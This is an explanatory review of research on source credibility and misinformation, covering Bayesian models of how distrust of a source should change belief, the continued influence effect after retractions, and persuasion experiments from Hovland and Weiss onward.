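# Source credibility and misinformation: how distrust of a source changes what people believe

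## What source credibility means and how its effects are measured

Source credibility is how far an audience thinks a source knows the truth and is willing to tell it. People tend to give less weight to a claim when they distrust whoever made it. Psychologists call this discounting, and they have run experiments on it since the persuasion studies at Yale around 1950. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) provides an example in a short, entirely fictional news story. In it, a women's health researcher, Dr Alana Rivett, announces that a blood-pressure drug called Cendexyl also effectively treats menopause symptoms. A gynaecologist then reveals that Rivett did not disclose her funding from Pharmarix, the company behind Cendexyl.

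The gynaecologist has offered no evidence about the drug, and Cendexyl may work perfectly well. But anyone inclined to believe Rivett now has a reason to believe her less. It isn't obvious how much less, or whether a reader who has already accepted the claim can discard it, though readers in the experiment partly did.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

The Yale researchers divided credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, and most later work has kept the division. *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* defines expertise as a communicator's qualifications or ability to know the truth about a topic, and trustworthiness as the communicator's motivation to tell the truth rather than bend it for some gain, such as a sale. Aristotle listed practical intelligence, virtuous character and good will, and *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in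 a Digital Age* mentions modern rating scales that add dynamism, composure and attractiveness. The two-part version seems to be enough for claims of fact.

*Whom to Believe?*, a study of brain activity during credibility judgements, treats expertise and trustworthiness as independent parts of credibility, since an honest source may not know the facts. Rivett has the opposite problem, because people have questioned her motives but not her training.

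Studies of "low-credibility sources" have often lowered different aspects of credibility. *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* varied expertise by giving characters more or less relevant jobs and education. It contrasts this with experiments by Foy and colleagues, which it describes as varying trustworthiness, and in which the unreliable characters were on drugs or paranoid. That label is debatable, because a paranoid witness may be entirely sincere but less able to know what is true. It is usually safer to compare experiments by what readers learned about the source than by the name the experimenters gave it.

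Credibility in this sense is a perception, separate from how often a source is actually right. Audiences can rarely observe a source's accuracy, so they rely on its reputation and past performance. Perception and accuracy can differ in either direction. Ecker and colleagues point out that accurate information can come from a poor source and that a generally credible source can pass on something false. Lowering a source's credibility therefore improves people's beliefs only to the extent that the source deserves less trust.

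### Attacking the source and correcting the claim

The gynaecologist's attack on Rivett is an example of source discreditation, which means giving people a reason to distrust a source, such as a conflict of interest, a poor record or a lack of expertise. A correction is a statement that the claim itself is false. Ecker and colleagues gave some readers a correction instead, in which the same gynaecologist did not mention money and said that, on the overall evidence, the claim about Cendexyl was "just entirely false". Other readers got both the discreditation and the correction.

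In practice, correcting a claim and discrediting its source are not fully separate. A correction also discredits the source a little, because it implies that the source was wrong, or worse, at least once. Less obviously, a message meant to discredit the source can also address the claim directly. The version about Rivett's funding ended by advising readers to disregard her claims about Cendexyl, and some readers may have followed that advice rather than working out for themselves what the funding implied.

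Researchers call the source of the original claim the informant, and the source that later withdraws or denies it the retractor. Here, Rivett is the informant and the gynaecologist is the retractor. Readers may find either one more or less credible, and a reader who distrusts the gynaecologist has little reason to change their mind about Rivett's claim.

The timing of a discounting cue may also matter. Such a cue is information that gives a reason to doubt a message, such as a distrusted author's name, and a reader can meet it before or after the claim. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes low credibility as a possible forewarning, which lets people guard their beliefs while they read. Someone who learns about the source afterwards has to revise an understanding that already includes the claim. This favours early warnings, but Ecker and colleagues raise a possible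 advantage of later ones, because a cue next to a headline competes with it for attention, while a statement that comes afterwards gets the reader's full attention. Researchers are still studying this question. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, compared an early warning about the source with a later correction of the content.

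The effect of an early cue about the source may also fade. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, reported that people discounted material from "untrustworthy" sources at first, but over time tended to separate the content from the source. When a message that people first discounted becomes more persuasive after a delay, psychologists call this a sleeper effect. Influence campaigns, meaning organised attempts to change an audience's views, often hide who is speaking so that the audience has no source cue that would lead them to discount the message.

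In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) define misinformation as any demonstrably false or otherwise misleading information, whatever its source or intention. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads deliberately, and they note that intent is hard to prove without legal or historical documents. Their definition of misinformation includes a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was technically accurate, but it suggested that the vaccine caused the death, and there was no evidence for that at the time.

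Some researchers count anything from a low-credibility outlet as misinformation. This shortcut is reasonable for measuring how much dubious material circulates, but it is awkward for studying how a source affects belief, because it builds the source's reputation into the definition of a false claim. An older usage can also mislead. In memory research, the "misinformation effect" is the distortion of a witness's memory by details picked up after the event, for instance from a leading question. Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026), in *False memories to fake news*, traced how the present meaning developed alongside the older one. They found 118 papers from 2011 with "misinformation" in their catalogue records, and 3,380 from 2023.

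### The warehouse fire

Claims often keep shaping people's reasoning after a correction or retraction, which is called the continued influence effect. The standard way to measure it comes from a story about a fire, which Johnson and Seifert (1993) adapted from earlier work by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, they gave the story to University of Michigan undergraduates as a booklet of short messages.

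The messages arrive in the order an investigation might produce them. A fire breaks out in a stationery warehouse, and the fire captain suspects a short circuit in the wiring of a closet. In the fifth message, a police investigator named Lucas passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Later messages describe thick oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, which fit this explanation. In the eleventh message, Lucas reports that the closet had been empty. A comparison group instead reads that two injured firefighters have left hospital, so it receives no correction about the paint and gas.

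After reading, the students wrote down what they remembered and what they thought had caused the fire. They spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and then answered a questionnaire. Ten questions asked for facts from the messages, and ten others required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. The inference questions did not mention paint or gas, because the method tests whether students bring up the discredited cause unprompted. A coder who did not know which version each student had read counted the answers that fitted that cause.

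Students who read the retraction gave 3.40 such answers on average, against 3.88 for those who did not. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable, even though 80% of the students who read the retraction recalled it. A third group, who read about paint and gas only as stock in a shop across the street, averaged 1.13. The higher averages seem to have depended on the materials explaining something, not just being mentioned.

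A second experiment added a group that never read the claim. These students read that the closet was empty and that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags, which pointed to arson.

| What the students read | Inferences that fit the paint-and-gas account | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, never withdrawn | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Claim, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 3.71 |
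| Claim, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| No claim, signs of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The bottom row shows that, without a control group for comparison, a score above zero isn't evidence that the misinformation affected people's answers. People who had never heard of the paint still scored 2.10 in the first column, presumably because the coder also counted answers that blamed carelessness, which is natural to suspect after a fire. The columns also differ in the third row. Students given another cause mostly stopped reasoning from the paint and gas but kept mentioning them.

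Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, explain that comparing people who read a retraction with people who saw no retraction shows whether it had any effect. Comparing them with people who never saw the claim arguably shows whether the retraction eliminated the claim's influence. This second baseline is hard to arrange. In one of their later experiments, the control group read the retraction without the original claim, so these people still heard about a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas, and they referred to the materials as often as everyone else did. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It’s false, but I keep thinking*, thought this result could equally mean that the retraction had worked completely. They ran the study again in French with a control group that read nothing about paint, and the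 continued influence effect reappeared, though it was much smaller than in the original.

In the warehouse story, Lucas delivers both the claim and the retraction, and readers are given no reason to distrust him. The basic task therefore shows how people handle a withdrawn claim but very little about how they handle a suspect source. To study that, researchers have to separate the informant from the retractor and vary what readers know about each, as in the Cendexyl story.

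### What the scores mean

Many recent experiments use rating scales instead of written answers. Ecker and colleagues had each reader rate five statements per story from 0 to 10, for example that health insurance should cover Cendexyl for menopausal symptoms. They reversed the scores for statements that pointed the other way, then averaged the ratings to get a misinformation reliance score, which measures how far someone's answers draw on the false claim. Readers who had seen no claim about Cendexyl, or about the other stories' subjects, averaged 4.11, and readers who had seen the claims unchallenged averaged 6.87. The useful part of the scale is therefore under three points wide, and a score of 5 does not mean that people half believe the claim. The baseline was also well above zero in Laurent and colleagues' study, where readers divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six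 questions. The control group put 15.8 points in total on the false answers, close to the 15 expected if people spread their points evenly.

Researchers also measure outcomes other than reliance. They may ask people directly whether they believe the claim, or have them rate the source, such as how much they would trust what Rivett says about women's health treatments in future, or whether they would believe a new claim if she made it. Other studies record whether people would share a post. These outcomes can differ. Across the groups in Johnson and Seifert's first experiment, 64.5% of students mentioned the paint or gas at least once without qualification, but only 13.1% blamed them when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. Similarly, a reader could conclude that Rivett is a shill and still suspect that Cendexyl works, because the idea is plausible enough without her.

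Van der Linden and colleagues note that people knowingly share false stories for social reward or because the stories are entertaining. Reducing belief in a story may therefore not reduce sharing. They also find that misinformation has very large effects on beliefs, considerably smaller effects on attitudes, and small effects on intentions and behaviour. The effects of countermeasures probably shrink in the same way from beliefs to behaviour.

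Discernment, which is belief in true claims minus belief in false ones, helps researchers avoid mistaking general suspicion for a better ability to tell true from false. Suppose readers rate their belief in true headlines at 7 out of 10 and in false ones at 4, and a warning about sources lowers both ratings by two points. Belief in the false headlines halves, but discernment stays at 3 because belief in the true ones falls by the same amount.

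Effect sizes are reported in several units. If 40% of one group and 30% of another believe a claim, the effect is ten percentage points. A standardised difference, written *d*, is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of individual scores. Laurent and colleagues found a *d* of 0.69, so their groups' averages were about two-thirds of a standard deviation apart (the original warehouse experiment gave 1.52). Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in scores associated with the experimental condition, after variation due to the other factors in the design is set aside. It was 0.25 for the five versions of Ecker and colleagues' stories. Every reader in their experiment saw every condition, which tends to make partial eta squared larger because the calculation excludes stable differences between readers. Their 0.25 is therefore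 not equivalent to a 0.25 from an experiment that used separate groups of readers.

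## Theory: how much a distrusted source should change a belief

Bayes' rule is the usual tool for working out how much to discount a claim from a distrusted source. It updates the probability that a claim is true when new evidence arrives. Here the only evidence is that the source made the claim. How much this should change a reader's belief depends on how much more likely the source was to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. If the source would have made the claim either way, the reader's belief should not change.

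The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a simple model on this idea in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and most of this section's arithmetic comes from that model. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, treat it as one of the two main models in the field.

### A source that may be guessing

In the model, a source is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable source asserts the claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. An unreliable source asserts the claim with probability *a*, whether or not it is true. The reader doesn't know which kind of source this is, and starts with a probability *h* that the claim is true and a probability *r* that the source is reliable. Bovens and Hartmann assume that the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source are independent at the start. This seems fair, since whether Cendexyl relieves menopause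 symptoms has no bearing on whether Dr Rivett is reliable.

There are two ways for the source to assert a true claim. It may be reliable, with probability *hr*, or it may be unreliable and happen to make the claim anyway, with probability *h*(1 − *r*)*a*. It can assert a false claim only by being unreliable, which has probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)*a*. The reader divides the probability of a true assertion by the probability of any assertion:

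new belief = *h*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] / [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*]

Suppose a reader gives Rivett's claim a 30% chance of being true before she makes it, is 80% sure that she is reliable, and thinks an unreliable researcher would be as likely to make the claim as not (*h* = 0.3, *r* = 0.8, *a* = 0.5). In 1,000 such cases, the claim is true in 300, and Rivett asserts it in 270 of those, 240 times because she is reliable and 30 times by luck. It is false in the other 700, and she asserts it in 70 of those. So 270 of her 340 assertions are true, and the reader's belief should rise from 0.3 to about 0.79.

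Then the gynaecologist reveals the funding from Pharmarix, and the reader's trust in Rivett drops to 0.2. By the same calculation, Rivett now makes 460 assertions, of which 180 are true, so belief should be about 0.39. If the reader is certain that Rivett is unreliable, 150 of 500 assertions are true, and belief returns to 0.3.

When readers lose all trust in a source, their belief in its claim should return to where it stood before the source made the claim, and no lower. In an experiment, readers who lose only some of their trust should still believe the claim more than a group that never saw it, so a little leftover belief is not an error.

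| Trust in the source beforehand (*r*) | Belief after the claim, *a* = 0.5 | Trust after the claim, *a* = 0.5 | Belief after the claim, *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

*All rows start from a belief of 0.3.*

People tend to overlook *a*, the chance that an unreliable source would make the claim, but it can matter as much as *r*, the trust placed in the source. A researcher paid by a company might praise its drug whatever the data showed, which would push *a* towards 1. News of a conflict of interest therefore arguably lowers trust and also makes the claim less informative at any given level of trust. A claim is more informative if an unreliable source would seldom make it, as with an admission against its own interest. If such a source would make the claim only one time in ten, even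 a trust of 0.2 raises belief from 0.3 to 0.6.

All this concerns claims that a reader has to take on somebody's word. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, distinguish such testimony from the transmission of evidence, as when a laboratory sends a doctor a test result and the doctor has to consider whether the laboratory mixed up the samples. The source's character should hardly count when readers can check an argument entirely for themselves. In the Bayesian treatment, attacking the speaker is reasonable to the extent that the audience was relying on the speaker's word, although textbooks on critical thinking have traditionally listed such attacks as a fallacy, the *ad hominem*.

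### An unlikely claim lowers trust in its source

Rivett was reliable in 240 of the 340 imagined cases in which she made her claim. The reader's trust in her should therefore fall from 0.8 to about 0.71, although nobody has yet shown that she is wrong or mentioned any funding. The general formula is

new trust = *hr* / [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*]

and trust falls whenever *h* is smaller than *a*, that is, whenever the claim is less likely to be true than an unreliable source is to make it. When *h* is larger than *a*, trust goes up. Belief and trust move together from the same starting values. A reader who first marked Rivett down for her surprising claim, and then used the lower figure to judge that very claim, would be counting the surprise twice.

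Collins and colleagues tested whether people use a claim to judge how reliable its source is when they know almost nothing else about the source. In one experiment 131 people, recruited largely through Lund University mailing lists, rated the reliability of characters such as "Michael, who is a clinical nurse specialist" or "Michael, who is a drug addict" from 0 to 10. They rated him again after reading a claim he had made, such as that one of the best remedies for a severe cough is plenty to drink or, for others, that it is valium. Expected claims raised the ratings by 0.45 points on average, and unexpected ones lowered them by 1.12.

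A repeat with 79 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, produced a similar rise for expected claims (0.51). The fall for unexpected claims was only 0.2, and its interval ran from a drop of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22, so the repeat does not show whether the fall is real.

In another experiment, 416 people read that Michael had told someone about the cough remedy and later said that a new medicine, Fluentem, could prevent heart attacks and strokes. They rated only the claim about Fluentem, and found it 0.64 points more convincing if his earlier remark had been expected. This is better evidence than the direct ratings, because nothing prompted participants to think about Michael's reliability. It also suggests that people carry the revised trust over to new topics. The effect is modest, though, and comparisons with a group that read no earlier remark were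 inconclusive.

### Sources that are usually wrong

In Bovens and Hartmann's model the worst possible source is a useless one. Erik Olsson, a philosopher at Lund and one of Collins's co-authors, developed a rival model that also allows for sources whose statements point away from the truth. The reader considers every possible accuracy, from 0 (always wrong) through 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (always right), and gives each some weight. If *m* is the average of these accuracies, the new belief is

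*mh* / [*mh* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*)]

With *m* = 0.5, belief stays at 0.3. With *m* = 0.2, it falls to about 0.10, because an assertion from a source that is wrong four times in five is evidence against the claim. The two models use different scales, which are easy to confuse. Someone with *r* = 0.2 in the coin-tossing version of Bovens and Hartmann's model is right 60% of the time, and putting *m* = 0.6 into Olsson's formula again gives 0.39. "I trust this person 20%" can therefore mean a weak reason to believe the claim or a fairly strong reason to reject it, depending on the scale.

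Collins and colleagues tested whether people ever treat a source as a reason to believe the opposite of what it says. They had 99 people rate how convincing a claim was without a source, then again with one. Reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.84 points on a ten-point scale. Unreliable sources lowered them by 0.72 points, and by 1.73 when the team repeated the experiment online with 79 people. The team interpreted the results as support for Olsson's model over Bovens and Hartmann's.

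Those drops may not prove that people treated the source as a guide to the opposite. People may assume that a claim given without a source comes from an ordinary, somewhat credible speaker, so their first rating already includes a little trust. On learning that the speaker is a drug addict, they would withdraw that trust, and their ratings would fall without any reversal of belief. Merdes and colleagues mention another possibility, an argument from ignorance, in which people reason that if this is the best support offered for the claim, perhaps no better support exists.

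Even an ideal reasoner has trouble telling a useless source from a lying one. Merdes and colleagues simulated readers who each received ten reports from a single source, testing sources at 21 levels of true accuracy. The readers began undecided about the claim and mildly trusting, expecting the source to be right about two times in three. Some revised their trust after every report, following one of the two models, while a comparison group kept its trust fixed. The groups' final beliefs were about equally accurate. None of the readers coped with a systematic liar, including those who used Olsson's model, which allows for such a source, because a reader who starts out trusting and has no outside check cannot distinguish consistent lies from consistent truths.

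Good background knowledge of how often such claims are true helped some simulated readers spot liars. But when nearly all such claims were true, or nearly all were false, readers who revised their trust relied so heavily on their expectations that they virtually ignored the reports. In those cases, readers using Olsson's model could do worse than readers whose trust never changed if the sources were accurate.

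Merdes and colleagues also found a dilemma in how a reader should handle a series of reports. A reader who updates trust after each report and uses the new level to judge the next will reach conclusions that depend on the order of the reports. Weighing all the reports together avoids this, but then only the reader's initial trust affects belief in the claim, not anything learned about the source along the way. Checking a source's past claims against what actually happened, where such a record exists, avoids most of these problems and is a much better test than whether the source agrees with us.

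### The same evidence, opposite conclusions

Differences in trust can also make people's beliefs diverge. Suppose two readers see the same two reports, in which outlet A asserts a claim and outlet B denies it. The first reader starts with a belief of 0.6 in the claim, and trusts A at 0.8 and B at 0.2. The second starts at 0.4, and trusts A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. Both apply Bovens and Hartmann's model correctly, with *a* = 0.5.

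This is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A report from an outlet trusted at 0.8 multiplies or divides the odds by 9, and one from an outlet trusted at 0.2 multiplies or divides them by 1.5. The first reader's odds therefore rise by a factor of 9/1.5, or six, and the second reader's fall by the same factor. The first reader's probability that the claim is true goes from 0.6 to 0.9, and the second reader's goes from 0.4 to 0.1.

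The two readers polarise without twisting the evidence to suit a prior opinion, which is how psychologists have often explained polarisation. In this model, if they trusted the outlets equally, the reports would push them both in the same direction, even if they started with different opinions about the claim. A single report can divide them over the source, because a reader who already finds the claim likely will trust the source more for making it, and a doubtful reader will trust it less. It can't divide them over the claim, because in this model an assertion never lowers belief in the claim. In Olsson's model it can, if one of them thinks the source is wrong more often than right.

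Collins and colleagues point out that this could easily build up, because people rarely learn for certain that a source has been wrong but constantly hear things they find unlikely, and each time they may trust the speaker a little less. Simulated societies of people who follow Olsson's rules typically polarise. But "without bias" describes only the updating. If the first reader had no good grounds for trusting A over B, updating correctly will not make that initial trust justified.

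### Ten voices or one

Agreement among weak sources can justify a strong belief. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, give the formula for any number of independent sources of the same quality. Each assertion multiplies the odds by

1 + *r* / [(1 − *r*)*a*]

which is 1.5 when *r* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.5. Ten such assertions multiply the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and lift belief from 0.3 to about 0.96. Ten strangers whom a reader barely trusts should thus leave the reader nearly certain, provided that each of them reached the conclusion separately. The reason is that people who are guessing would seldom all guess the same way.

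Now suppose that one person runs all ten accounts, as the operator of an influence campaign might, and decides once whether they will all push the claim. After the first account posts, the other nine are certain to follow, so their posts add no information and belief should stay at 0.39. A reader who judged each account's credibility correctly but assumed the accounts were independent would wrongly reach 0.96.

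The kind of unreliability also matters. Haenni and Hartmann also discuss sources that either tell the truth or deliberately lie. If ten independent sources of this kind agree on a claim, and each is truthful with probability only 0.2, their agreement nearly refutes it, because it is far more likely that all ten are lying than that all ten are telling the truth.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how well people notice when sources are not independent. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which participants were equally confident in a true consensus, where the agreeing parties drew on independent primary sources, and a false one, where they did not.

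In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) told 100 people that three economists, one after another, each said they were completely certain the UK stock market would crash within six months. Before hearing the predictions, participants put the chance at 32% on average. After the first economist's prediction, they thought a crash was more likely and the economist less reliable. Their trust in the first economist recovered as the second and third agreed.

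Bovens and Hartmann's model gives the same U-shaped path. With the numbers used above for ten weak sources, trust in the first source drops from 0.2 to 0.13 after its own report, rises above 0.2 at the fourth agreeing report, and reaches 0.32 after the tenth. Participants seem to have understood that if an unlikely claim begins to look true, the person who made it first deserves some credit. *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (2018), by the same team, had found this pattern in another group of 100.

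Participants then learned that all three economists had studied at the same school and followed the same theories. Belief in a crash fell, and it fell further if the school had a reputation for sloppy teaching. In a parallel story, biologists predicted that Norway's salmon population would grow. Participants already thought this likely, and their belief fell only if the school had a bad reputation. In a second experiment, another 100 people were not told how good the school was, and they still gave the predictions somewhat less weight because of the experts' shared background.

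These findings are compatible with Yousif and colleagues' if people can use information about dependence but don't look for it. Madsen and colleagues explicitly told participants about the shared schooling and asked for new ratings immediately afterward, whereas the operator of ten accounts wouldn't tell readers that one person runs them all. They also tested only whether ratings moved in the right direction, so the results don't show whether anyone would come down from 0.96 as far as 0.39.

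### When a retraction should leave something behind

A retraction can be treated as one more report, this time denying the claim. If *a* = 0.5 and the reader trusts an independent retractor exactly as much as the original source, the two reports cancel and belief should return to 0.3. Any belief above 0.3 would then be a mistake. But if the reader trusts the original source at 0.8 and the retractor at only 0.2, belief should fall only from 0.79 to 0.72. A sensible reader who doubts the retractor's credibility would therefore show some continued influence from the original claim.

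Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, add a less obvious reason why a retraction may not fully undo a claim. Whoever issues a retraction usually knows what the earlier claim was, so the two reports are not independent. If a reader trusts a company spokesperson at 0.8 but thinks an unreliable spokesperson would deny any damaging story, the spokesperson's denial is weaker evidence than one from somebody who, if unreliable, would only be guessing. After a claim from an informant trusted at 0.8, the spokesperson's denial should lower belief in the claim to about 0.44, still well above the starting point.

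In the warehouse story, Lucas, the police investigator, makes the report about paint and gas and later withdraws it. Suppose one judgement of reliability has to cover both messages. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source never contradicts itself, so Lucas must be unreliable and belief returns to where it began. That seems harsh if Lucas withdrew the report simply because he went back and checked the closet.

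The same team tested the idea in an earlier paper, *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Madsen, Desai and Pilditch, 2019). They gave 101 people four news stories, including one in which a police officer blamed a driver for a car accident. Beforehand, participants estimated how reliable each source was and how likely it was to report wrongly, including how a second report might depend on the first. The researchers entered the average estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to calculate what someone with those assumptions should conclude. After the retraction, the calculated belief stayed above its starting level, and the sources lost credibility instead.

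Participants trusted the contradicting sources less, and their answers to comprehension questions showed the usual continued influence. But when asked directly how likely the retracted cause was, they gave figures lower than the network's and lower than its starting level. That comparison is shaky, because the paper says in one place that its control group read no misinformation and in another that it read only the first report. In the 2020 paper, Desai and colleagues add that many individuals accepted the assumptions that would make continued influence rational, but very few carried out the full calculation. The argument therefore establishes that leftover belief can be justified, but gives much less support to the idea that people keep it for that reason, and psychologists have competing explanations based on memory.

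In *Retractions*, the economists Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2026) adapted a standard belief-updating task to test how much retractions change beliefs. They compared people's beliefs after a retraction with beliefs without the retracted information, and with beliefs after new information that should have had the same effect. By both measures, people changed their beliefs too little after a retraction. *Learning versus Unlearning*, a working-paper version of the study, estimated that retractions changed beliefs about a third less than equivalent new information did.

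Participants also took longer over retractions, judged them less accurately and varied more in their answers, so Gonçalves and colleagues think retractions are harder to reason about. To use one, a person has to work out what they would have believed without the earlier information. Ordinary biases in updating did not explain the whole shortfall, so some of the retracted information's influence would probably remain even if the retractor were more credible.

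### Doubting where a message came from

So far the reader has known who was speaking and doubted only whether to believe them. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, offer a more general theory, in which a person hears how a piece of evidence came about and doubts that account. The person gives the stated account a weight τ (tau), their trust in it, and gives the rest to an alternative explanation. They then apply Bayes' rule to the mixture:

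chance of seeing the evidence = τ × (its chance on the stated account) + (1 − τ) × (its chance on the alternative)

Bovens and Hartmann's model is a special case in which the stated account is that the source reports the truth, the alternative is that it asserts the claim with probability *a* whether or not the claim is true, and τ equals *r*.

Noor and Yang's theory makes a distinctive prediction about rare messages. If someone fully trusts the stated account, a message's effect depends only on how many times likelier it is if the claim is true than if it is false, but if they have doubts, it also depends on how likely the message was overall. Noor and Yang give the example of a text from a sibling's number asking for money, which might come from a scammer.

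Suppose there is a 10% chance that your sibling needs money, and a 1% chance that a scammer controls their phone number and would certainly ask for some. One sibling texts often, and would send such a request with probability 0.5 if in need and 0.005 if not. Another rarely texts, and both probabilities are a hundred times smaller. Either sibling is 100 times more likely to send the request when in need, so a fully trusting person would put the chance of real need at 92% in both cases. Allowing for the 1% chance of a scammer lowers that figure to 79% for the frequent texter and 14% for the rare one. A very small suspicion can greatly weaken a message's effect on belief when the real sender would have been unlikely to send it.

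Two experiments cited by Noor and Yang give some support for this. In Saeed (2026), people updated less on average when the signal they saw was rarer, even though the ratio and their starting beliefs were held fixed. In Hu (2026), 95% of participants behaved as though they were not completely confident in the description of the evidence they received. If that holds widely, people who appear to underreact to good information in experiments may partly be allowing for the chance that the experimenter's account of it is wrong.

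## Persuasion experiments: who is believed, and whether disbelief lasts

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a reader should discount a claim, but only experiments can show how much people actually do. Researchers usually give everyone the same message and change only the name of its author. Hovland and Weiss did this at Yale in 1951, and they also tested whether people still discounted the message a month later.

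The 61 readers saw articles on four current topics. On each topic, some readers saw the article attributed to a trusted source and others to a distrusted one. An article on atomic submarines, for example, was attributed either to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, or to *Pravda*, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party. Readers gave their opinions immediately after reading and again four weeks later.

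Two later reviews converted the results into standard deviations. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) reports how much more the trusted author persuaded people than the distrusted one. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) reports how far readers of the distrusted author moved towards the article's position over the four weeks.

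| Topic | Trusted author's advantage at once | Advantage after four weeks | Later movement among readers of the distrusted author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic submarines | 0.83 | 0.17 | +0.28 |
| Steel shortage | 0.45 | 0.10 | +0.32 |
| Antihistamines | 0.38 | 0.09 | +0.14 |
| Future of cinemas | 0.03 | −0.03 | +0.13 |

The advantage averaged 0.42 at first and 0.08 four weeks later, so by then the author's name hardly mattered. The gap narrowed because readers of trusted authors drifted back from the articles' position and readers of distrusted authors moved slightly towards it. The second shift is surprising, but the evidence for it is weak. It appeared on all four topics, but was small enough on each to be chance. There are also no figures for people who read no article, whose opinions may have shifted too.

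The readers had not simply forgotten who wrote the articles. Most of them could still name the source after four weeks.

### The size of the effect

The immediate result was fairly typical. Kumkale and colleagues pooled 53 datasets covering about 4,500 people and found that trusted sources had an initial advantage of 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. At a second test, about two weeks later on average, the advantage was 0.21 or 0.23. With a difference of 0.35, a randomly chosen reader of the trusted version would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the distrusted version about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the source made no difference.

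Older reviews by Wilson and Sherrell and by Pornpitakpan also found that credible sources generally persuade people more. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* summarises a more recent experiment by Heinbach and colleagues. In it, an invented article about superfoods changed people's attitudes more when it seemed to come from the website of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German broadsheet, than from that of the tabloid *Bild*.

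These comparisons don't show whether trust makes a message more persuasive or distrust makes it less persuasive. Kumkale and Albarracín also looked at messages that came with no information about the source, and found them about as persuasive as messages from trusted sources. They presume that people take an unnamed source to be credible. If so, most of the gap arises because distrust makes messages less persuasive.

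However, a discounting cue doesn't remove all of a message's influence. In 26 sets of data, people who read a message with such a cue still ended up 0.19 standard deviations closer to its position than people who read no message. This may be reasonable, because the messages contained arguments that readers could judge for themselves.

The effect of expertise in online health posts seems to be smaller. Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of source expertise*, reviewed 25 studies that compared experts, such as doctors and health agencies, with ordinary users. In the experiments, which typically kept the content of the posts the same, experts were more persuasive by an average of only 0.20 standard deviations (plausible range 0.01 to 0.39), and individual results varied widely. In one experiment with TikTok videos about depression and suicide, viewers found a speaker who identified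 as a clinical psychologist less credible than a casually dressed speaker in a bedroom.

The figure of 0.20 is better read as the extra weight people give to an expert than as the weight they take away from a source they distrust, because readers don't necessarily distrust an ordinary user. Someone who has lived with an illness may know useful things about it, and readers may have no reason to doubt their motives.

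Simmonds and colleagues suggest two other reasons why the effect is small. People may not notice who posted something, or they may doubt that the expert is genuine, which is sensible where signs of expertise are easy to fake. An experiment by Lee and Sundar gives some support to the explanation based on doubt. A doctor's tweets were more persuasive than a layperson's when both had many followers, but less persuasive when both had few. However, two other papers found no comparable pattern. Inattention would explain why famous health agencies had no clear advantage over individual doctors unknown to readers.

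Expertise had no consistent effect on sharing either. Of 17 comparisons, seven found that people shared experts' posts more than ordinary users' posts, four found the opposite, and six found no difference. Most of these studies counted shares of real posts, so dull or technical writing by experts could have hidden some benefit of their expertise.

### When people rely on the source instead of the arguments

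Two theories may explain why the source matters much more in some cases than in others. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people who are able and motivated to think about a message take a "central route" and judge its arguments. People who lack the ability or motivation take a "peripheral route" and rely on something easier to judge, such as the speaker's credentials.

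According to the heuristic-systematic model, associated with Shelly Chaiken, people think only as much as they need to reach the level of confidence they want. A simple rule such as "experts can be trusted" may be enough. If it isn't, they also examine the arguments, and the rule and the arguments can then influence them at the same time.

Both theories predict that the source will matter most to people who know little, care little or have no time to think. They also predict that opinions based on careful thought will last longer than opinions based on a shortcut.

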